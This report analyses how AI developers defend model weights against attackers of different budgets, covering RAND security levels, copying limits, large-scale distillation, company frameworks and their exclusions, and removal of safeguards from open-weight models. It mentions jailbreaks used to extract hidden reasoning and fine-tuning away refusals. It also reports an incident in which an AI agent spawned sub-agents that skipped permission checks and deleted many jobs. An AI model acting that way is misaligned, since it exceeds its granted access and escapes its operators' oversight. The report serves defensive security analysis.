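
Safeguards don't stop a thief who has the weights, so a company that relies on safeguards also has to argue that nobody within the assumed budget can steal the weights.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that defined the OC grades, provides a method for choosing defences against an assumed attacker. The method combines RAND's 1-to-5 scores for the 38 attack routes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers of the OC grade with the same number. A route is feasible for an attacker if it scores above 1, and a defence belongs in the lowest level whose attacker can feasibly use the route it blocks. For example, bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so the main defences against corrupt employees start at SL3.

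Each score gives a range for the probability that a single operation succeeds, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND assumes that the attacker is the most capable kind in the grade and that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 protections. If the route is to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence too. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would require other routes. The score also accounts for attackers who could use a route but would find it too risky or expensive.

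RAND's scores give these totals:

| Grade | Feasible routes (score above 1) | Routes with more than a 60% chance (score of 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

A company can use the scores to see where it needs defences, but not to estimate how likely a theft is once they are in place. In the notation used earlier, a security level specifies *B* but not *p*. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most OC5 operations. A company that cites a level in its safety case still has to estimate the remaining risk.

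The 20% cut-off also favours the defender. Nine routes score 1 for OC3. If each had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried all nine would have a 37% chance of succeeding with at least one. However, RAND used judgement as well as the cut-off, revising the lists with its experts and adding overlapping defences in case some failed.

### What each level adds

Most SL1 protections come with modern cloud services and office software. The company limits and logs access to the weights, requires two-factor authentication, and usually installs updates within two weeks. One person may be enough to run security.

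At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, and employees need a physical security key to access them. Outside specialists test the system, and somebody qualified is on call day and night. The main difficulty is doing all this everywhere, because one neglected server can make the other protections useless. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

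SL3 changes how researchers work. Even authorised people can use the weights only through software that returns limited results, or in a sealed room on a computer with no outside connections. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, at most 50 should have direct access in a sealed room, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Many existing tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings need the full weights, so using them would break these rules. Two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and security reviews can cause long delays.

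At SL4, the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose machines at critical points. It keeps the weights in physically separate setups and connects them to the outside through simple, specialised chips that can't run other programs. Where possible, it uses confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and releases only the model's answers. The company waits at least 24 hours before applying changes to the code that controls access, so that more people can spot a malicious one. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review, so engineers would have to put great effort into securing it or write their own. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet these requirements.

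RAND states many of the costs as staff numbers. An SL3 security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's workforce, whichever is larger, and an SL4 team has about 100 or more. At an assumed $300,000 per person, the smallest such teams would cost $7.2 million and $30 million a year. The SL4 payroll alone is three times the budget of the OC4 operation the team is meant to stop, although it also pays for defence against every other attack that year. The SL4 team can also veto product decisions, so some products come out late or not at all.

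SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the system running. Research and training that need direct access to the weights take place on a completely isolated network, behind armed guards, and nobody works there alone. Engineers may not connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault, and they cannot recover data if they lose its decryption key.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most disputed measures were those that would most harm productivity and collaboration, so part of the disagreement may be about whether that harm is acceptable.

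### The break between SL3 and SL4

Eight routes score 1 for OC3 and higher for OC4. RAND's scores translate into these chances against a company with basic protections:

| Route | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoors in access-control products or standards | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| Reconstructing weights from the model's answers | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Reading signals that equipment leaks | 20–40% | 40–60% |
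| Getting past guards and door controls | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Defeating tamper-resistant hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Planting an agent as a job candidate | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Using leverage over the company itself | 40–60% | Over 80% |

A ninth route, military takeover, becomes feasible only for OC5.

Suppose a company's safety case shows a good defence against each of the 29 routes open to an OC3 attacker. The argument may be sound for an attacker with $1 million. It fails for an OC4 attacker with $10 million because it doesn't cover planted agents, leaking signals or the six other routes that become available at OC4.

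The extra $9 million is only part of the reason. A criminal gang could spend it on more hackers and better tools, but would still lack trained spies, legal cover and access to communications networks. A state needs years to build these, and RAND's budget for the operation doesn't include them. A company that describes its assumed attacker as "someone with $10 million" therefore hasn't said whether its argument must cover the eight routes.

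States also get better results from routes that criminals already use. The chance that an attacker has a large stock of zero-days rises from 20–40% for OC3 to 60–80% for OC4. RAND therefore recommends more independent layers of security at higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

In an example with invented numbers, a criminal gang has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, so it has a 9% chance of getting through two. A state with a 60% chance per layer would get through two layers 36% of the time and four layers 13% of the time. A top-priority operation with an 80% chance per layer would get through eight layers 17% of the time. If the number of layers doubles with each level of attacker, the chance of getting through all of them rises only from 9% to 17%, provided the layers are independent. An agent who becomes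 an administrator of several layers could get through them all at once.

### How long copying takes

The weights of leading models take up terabytes, and a thief working over a network has to get that data out without anyone stopping the transfer:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ permitted outbound rate.

If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a line that carries one gigabit a second can copy them in about four and a half hours. At SL4, the company uses hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to restrict the total output of each protected setup. RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years.

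A thief may not need a full copy of the weights. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the total size to a quarter. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND warns that a portion of the weights, such as 25%, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink two terabytes of weights to 125 gigabytes.

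| Permitted outbound rate | Full copy (2,000 GB) | Reduced copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| One gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 GB a year | 20 years | 15 months |

Fifteen months is long enough for a model to become dated and for the company to notice the theft. If the company has a 10% chance each month of discovering the thief, the thief has a 21% chance of finishing undetected. If the monthly chance is 3%, as in the earlier estimate for intrusions by states, the thief's chance rises to 63%.

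SL3 includes an even lower limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which two terabytes would take about 570 years to copy. But this limit applies to only one way of working with the weights, so a thief who gets in another way can ignore it, whereas the SL4 limit covers every connection. At SL5, RAND adds a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives and documents. That is 30% of a two-terabyte model's weights a year, so the SL4 limit, which still applies to network connections, is much stricter. The monthly limit is stricter only for models larger than 12 terabytes.

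RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate work without stopping theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move from SL3 to SL4 by increasing the time covert copying takes from minutes and hours to days and years.

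Several routes escape the calculation:

- An employee or burglar can carry out a drive that holds the whole model.
- Soldiers can seize the machines.
- A thief can look for a less secure copy elsewhere, which RAND gives an OC4 attacker more than an 80% chance of exploiting at an average company.
- Equipment can leak signals through a channel that the company doesn't know about and so hasn't limited.

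Running many copies of the model also weakens the limit. If a company runs 50 protected setups, each with its own 5% allowance, a thief who controls all of them can take a different part of the weights from each and assemble a full copy in about five months.

### What SL5 still needs

In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company would need their advice, for example, on tamperproof enclosures and on which hardware and software suppliers to trust.

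Other measures need years of engineering. Banks and internet companies already use hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that work with a secret key without revealing it. RAND wants a version that can hold and run an entire AI model, but knew of none. The designers of such a device would have to decide how thousands of chips could share weights during training without giving a thief the same access.

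The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to shorten the time AI companies need to reach SL5, so that they can do so by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, such as constructing shielded buildings and getting security features into chips. Its acknowledgements list security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, though that doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

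The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" on this network, each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Companies would have to move any data over that limit between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

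This isolation would be very expensive for a company that earns its money from customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly considering a company close to automating its own AI research, when more of a model's value would come from internal use.

Money can't quickly close some of the reported gaps in security. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to protect the data inside them, and commercial chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that someone has altered to sabotage a model. Private background checks may be too weak to find a state's agents, in which case companies would need the government's help or new legal powers.

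According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the Intelligence Security Lab is also working on the problem by developing highly secure computing clusters. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, an author of the RAND study, has called for a national effort to reach SL5.

### Copying abilities by mass querying

An attacker will usually take the cheapest route that works. Suppose a thief could get a company's weights by hacking its network for $8 million, planting an employee for $3 million, or breaking into a supplier's poorly protected server for $200,000. The effort to break is then $200,000, and doubling the cost of hacking the company's network wouldn't raise it.

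Distillation may take less effort than stealing the weights. A rival trains its own model on the target's answers to millions of questions. In the September 2026 warning mentioned earlier, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the companies had used billions of tokens in exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They alleged that one of the six, Moonshot AI, had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5.

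The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically when one route closed. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the firms also used jailbreaks to extract reasoning that the American companies hide. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than government direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

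The cost appears modest. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's finding that three of these companies made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An outside researcher estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, they would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, which is well within the budget of an OC4 operation, and the method requires no spies or zero-days. If the tokens were divided equally, each company's share would be 8 to 21 times the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model.

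Distillation doesn't produce an exact copy, and nobody outside these companies knows how much they gained. CNAS argues that such competitive firms are unlikely to have kept paying for something that didn't work. It adds that proving this is hard because researchers would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data they don't have. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect from distillation, but their developers may simply have put more work into those subjects. In April, a White House official said only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

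In 2024, RAND estimated that an OC4 attacker had a 20–40% chance of succeeding at distillation and warned that this could change quickly. The reported campaigns suggest the estimate is now too low, at least for well-funded developers.

The SL4 output limit would stop distillation on this scale, but it would also cut off most customers. At about four bytes a token, 100 gigabytes a year is 25 billion tokens, a sixth of the lowest estimate for the three companies. A developer that sells access has to rely on spotting suspicious accounts instead. That is harder when customers reach the model through a cloud provider that has promised not to share their requests with the developer. The three agencies suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way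 of knowing.

A safety case should specify whether it claims to prevent theft of the weights or to prevent others from gaining the model's dangerous abilities. Even if no OC4 attacker can copy a company's weights, a competitor could reproduce the same dangerous ability in a model with weaker safeguards.

### Protecting research ideas

Stealing the methods used to build a model can also save an attacker years of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved about every eight months the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance. At that rate, a developer who stole a year's worth of new methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

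Ideas leak more easily than weights because they are small and exist in many places, including code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. At 400 kilobytes an hour, two terabytes of weights would take 570 years to send, while a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 90 seconds. An employee can also explain the method in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways ideas can leak, and even an OC1 attacker can readily use those that depend on human contact or carelessness.

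Output limits do little to protect knowledge of methods, so the main defence is to divide that knowledge. Fewer people know each method, and even fewer know how all the methods fit together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which add to the protections for weights. The first two consist mostly of standard good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, separate networks and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. The fourth and fifth could involve shielded offices, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

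These restrictions would probably disrupt research more than protecting weights to the same level, since a company can restrict access to a file without stopping its scientists from talking to each other. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its ideas. The remaining risk would come mainly from rival developers and states, because anyone who steals an idea still needs the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it.

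## Which attackers companies and regulators leave out

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains which dangers they test for and how they will respond. It often also indicates which thieves the company's security should stop. This amounts to assuming an attacker budget, although companies usually describe types of attacker instead of giving figures.

### What the companies promise

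Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. An appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the attackers these protections cover. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they are criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, along with state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days.

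Other companies describe attackers differently. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability. xAI's August 2025 framework aims to stop motivated non-state attackers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists types of security control without tying them to a RAND level or a grade of attacker.

| Company and case | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out |
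|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, states with novel zero-day chains |
| Google DeepMind, models that help with weapons or hacking | Up to OC2 | OC3 and above |
| Google DeepMind, models that greatly speed up AI research | Up to OC3 | OC4 and OC5 |
| Google DeepMind, models that automate AI research | Up to OC4 | OC5 |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication |
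| OpenAI | No grade stated | No grade stated |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so anyone relying on a row should check for a newer version.

Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for a model that could help people build weapons. RAND designed that level for attackers with up to $10,000, so it isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled senior researcher. Google may protect such a model better than it recommends, but a safety case would need separate evidence of that.

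OpenAI's position is harder to assess because it neither names nor excludes any attackers. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it would halt development of a model that reached its highest risk category, "Critical", until it had specified security standards for that category. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), OpenAI now says its Astra model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The standard OpenAI applies to Astra therefore matters more than its general list of controls, and a safety case for the model should specify which attackers that standard covers.

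### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all make some of their protections depend on what other developers do. Google DeepMind describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society if only one company adopted them. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes most clearly between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry, listing them side by side.

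| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Stop individuals and small teams, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Stop well-resourced groups, probably with security close to SL4 |
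| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects and monitor all critical development work | Stop users backed by top states, and insiders up to the chief executive, probably with security close to SL4 |

In the second row, Anthropic recommends protection that it doesn't promise to provide. Its example is an attacking team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. That is more money than an OC3 operation has, so ASL-3 may not stop such a team from stealing the weights.

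In the third row, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even teams backed by top states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. But RAND designed SL4 to stop those states' standard operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for one of their few OC5 operations. A developer that reached SL4 would still have to explain why no state would mount one.

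Anthropic would base the required security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If two countries joined such a regime, developers in each would no longer have to treat the other as a threat to their model weights. A safety case that relied on this exclusion would need evidence that the members were keeping the agreement, because joining would not reduce their ability to steal weights.

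Anthropic makes some firm commitments about competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Neither commitment covers the case that seems most likely, in which several companies have similar capabilities and at least one has weak protections.

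### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, covered states as well as non-state attackers. It promised that ASL-3 security would make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and impossible for states without "significant expense", though it didn't specify an amount.

In October 2024, Anthropic's policy put state programmes in scope if they used broad, untargeted techniques, and mostly out of scope if they specifically targeted Anthropic. This distinction depends on what the attackers do. By May 2025, the policy's test for ASL-3 was whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights.

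On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the promise again. The promise had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, including those acting alone. Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its updates page as a minor revision to a footnote.

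Anthropic gave three reasons in the policy's changelog. First, the danger from chemical and biological weapons came from many people using an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to allow than theft. Second, few employees could steal a model. Third, the main danger from automated AI research was that AI systems would sabotage the company's work from within, which doesn't require stealing weights.

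The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one thief can give a model to everyone by posting the weights online. Anthropic can block a jailbreak it learns about, but it can't recall published weights. The comparison should therefore consider how long each kind of access would last, as well as how likely it is.

The second reason depends on how few employees have access and how trustworthy each is. Suppose 50 people could copy the weights, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5%. With 20 people it is about 2%, which is one reason RAND recommends limiting how many people can make copies.

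For models that automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect against both theft and malicious insiders with the highest levels of access. This weakens the third reason, at least for more advanced systems.

A company may also struggle to detect insiders it does intend to stop. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't access the model's weights, and nothing suggests they were especially sophisticated.

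In another incident, described by ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring these agents and discovered them only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident. A thief using the same unmonitored route would have tried to avoid causing such obvious damage.

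### What the law requires

European and Californian rules leave most of the choice of attacker to the companies.

| Rule | Attackers named | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | None, but security must be appropriate to the company's own goal |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Internal or external parties" | None |
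| US federal law | No comparable standard | None |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company that signs must set a security goal that states which attackers its protections are intended to stop, taking into account what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. An earlier draft required at least RAND's SL3, but the final version doesn't specify a level.

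A company that signs the code can't leave insiders out of its goal altogether. The code doesn't specify how skilled an insider the company must be able to stop, so Anthropic, which has signed it, could argue that covering ordinary employees is enough. Leaving out state-backed attackers would be harder to justify. Anthropic expects people to keep seeking jobs there under false identities, and state-backed attackers who do this are surely "expected threat actors". A regulator could reasonably ask a company that excludes them why.

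California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, and then to follow what they published. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company that promises to stop only amateur hackers could comply more easily than one that promises to stop states and falls short.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Readers can therefore check the justification for the reasons behind a new exclusion, although the state doesn't have to approve those reasons.

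The US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 controlling exports of the most advanced closed model weights, but announced in May that it would rescind the rule. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, but acknowledged that transparency alone was not sufficient for advanced AI. Publishing a framework would help outsiders find which attackers it leaves out, but wouldn't protect anyone from those attackers.

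### The December 2026 reviews

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

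Accounts of the story differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also puts the companies at or just below SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The difference matters for claims about criminals, since a company just below SL3 may be vulnerable to some OC3 attackers. By all of these accounts, neither company has the security RAND recommends against states.

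Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This objection is reasonable because the lack of access makes the ratings less certain, but it doesn't show that the real level of security is higher. An outside reviewer may underrate a company's security because they can't see every secret control, or overrate it because they can't see a forgotten server or a contractor platform with missing filters.

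The objection also matters little for state attackers, because Anthropic reached much the same conclusion itself. According to both ai.rud.is and Faisal, the company said in August that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop the most capable state attackers. Faisal adds that Anthropic is investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

Even the reported shortfall from SL3 may be partly due to Anthropic's own exclusions. RAND's OC3 category includes insiders with as much access as a senior researcher, so a company has to defend against them to reach SL3. Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. If Anthropic counts insiders with a senior researcher's access as sophisticated, it could meet its own standard and still fall short of RAND's.

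Outsiders have little evidence to settle the dispute. Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them and, as ai.rud.is notes, didn't say which six. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of the report, but according to thezvi it had not done so. A reviewer with full access could publish a rating and list the attackers it covers without revealing the weaknesses.

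### Whether companies should exclude states

The main argument for excluding states is that no company can stop the strongest ones alone. RAND concluded this about SL5, and nuclear regulators concluded it about private guards. A company couldn't support a promise to withstand any state, and customers or officials who believed the promise might take risks because of it.

This argument justifies excluding OC5, but RAND didn't say that SL4 was impossible. A company that excludes every targeted state attack also excludes OC4 operations, which are far more common. No developer can stop OC4 operations today, but that may reflect what companies have chosen to build. Anthropic itself recommends security close to SL4, which suggests that it considers this level achievable, at least with enough time and cooperation.

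A second reason for the exclusion is the burden that SL4 security would put on a company. The company would have to pay for a large security team, but slower work would probably be the larger burden, because it would delay everything, including safety research. Anthropic worries that if careful developers fall behind, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

How much one company's security helps depends on whether its competitors have equally dangerous models. Suppose three companies have such models, and a state has an independent 30% chance of stealing each company's weights in a year.

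| Companies that improve their security | Chance of theft at each improved company | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 66% |
| One | 5% | 53% |
| All three | 5% | 14% |

If only one company had such a model, the same improvement would reduce the chance from 30% to 5%. The collective argument is therefore strong when competitors are close together but weak for a company with a clear lead. It is also a better argument for legal requirements than for doing nothing, since a law could make all three companies improve at once.

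Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, draws a similar conclusion. Faisal reports that she sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about the danger and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks governments should require them to do more. Her criticism is hardest to answer for a company that says its models could soon affect the balance of power between countries. States would gain the most from stealing such a model, so a safety argument that leaves them out misses the attackers who make the theft so serious.

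States also appear to be interested already. Constantin quotes the head of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects the problem to grow because it is using more data centres, run by providers with uneven security, and thinks models are improving faster than defences. Measures against distillation and misuse also make theft more attractive, because an attacker who can no longer get what they want through a customer account has more reason to steal the weights.

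The last argument for excluding some attackers is that doing so openly is honest. The blogger at ai.rud.is praises Anthropic for stating that theft by states is out of scope "rather than papering over it". This deserves credit, since a company that names no attackers is much harder to hold to account. But disclosure doesn't reduce the chance of theft, so it is useful only if the company also includes the excluded attackers in its estimate of the remaining risk.

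### How to spot an exclusion that empties a claim

A reader can start by adding the exclusion to the claim. "Our weights are well protected" might become "our weights are well protected unless a state targets us or a trusted employee steals them". If the longer sentence would change a decision about releasing the model, the safety case should state the exclusion in its conclusion, not only in an appendix.

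The next step is to estimate how much of the risk comes from the excluded attackers. Suppose a company's yearly chance of losing its weights is 2% from criminals, 1% from ordinary insiders and 10% from states, all independent. If it excludes states, it can truthfully report a risk of about 3%, but the total is nearly 13%. Halving the risk from criminals would reduce the reported figure by a third and the total by less than a tenth. A reader without a good figure for states can still ask how high it would have to be to change the decision.

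How much an excluded attacker matters depends on the harm. A state with its own weapons programme may not need a model that helps novices make known biological weapons, so a safety case about novices could leave out the state's own use of the weights. It would still have to consider whether novices could get the stolen model, for example if the state shared it or failed to protect its copy. But a safety case claiming that no foreign government could use the company's model to automate AI research could not exclude states, because they are the attackers the claim is about.

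If the company leaves the excluded attackers to the government, but no named agency has agreed to handle them, the safety case should count that risk as uncovered.

Labels such as "criminal" and "state" can also become outdated. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individual attackers. If a criminal group can now do what only a state could do when the company wrote its framework, an argument that relies on the old difference no longer covers that group, even though the framework still lists criminals. A company can avoid this problem by defining attackers by their resources and checking those limits whenever attackers gain better tools.

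## Models whose weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor users, ban accounts or make people install a fix. Even if the developer learned of a jailbreak on the first day, it couldn't stop anyone from using the jailbreak, so the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for a response wouldn't help.

Attackers can keep a copy of the weights and try again with methods developed later, so the assumed attacker effort has to include those methods. Attackers mainly need the computing power, data and skill to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

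The budget has an upper limit. An attacker who could build an equally capable model from scratch has much less need for the published one, so the safety argument mainly has to cover attackers who can't.

### One altered copy can serve everyone

The simplest way to alter a published model is to train it to stop refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, estimates that this takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. An OC1 attacker can do this, so trained refusals add very little to a safety case for published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

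Most people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has altered. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. Any of the three more capable groups can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

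If a professional team spends $200,000 altering a model and 10,000 people download it for free, the work costs the team $20 per user. A safety case that assumes a novice with $30,000 would therefore have to show that nobody with more money and skill is likely to alter the model and give it away. That is hard to show, because one such group is enough. The novice still needs enough computing power to run the altered model. Tse and colleagues think this requirement concentrates the risk from the largest models among well-resourced attackers, though a group with the right hardware could also sell access to others.

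Publishing one model can also make another easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, where monitoring makes the search harder. A company that publishes a small model and sells access to a larger, similar one may have to lower its estimate of the effort needed to jailbreak the larger model.

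### Assuming that the attacker succeeds

One way to argue that a published model is safe is to assume that attackers will remove its safeguards, and then measure what they would gain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. They tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

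OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who has strong machine-learning skills, can collect specialised training data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. That budget is at least as large as an OC3 operation's but smaller than OC4's $10 million. The attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate the attacker's skill, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few outsiders could match.

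The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including one that required it to find errors deliberately added to laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

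The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the published version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A developer who tested only the published version would have missed this capability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that the difference in dangerous capabilities between models with and without safeguards grew with model size, so testing only the published version could be a more serious mistake for larger models.

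The altered model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

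Training the model for hacking improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

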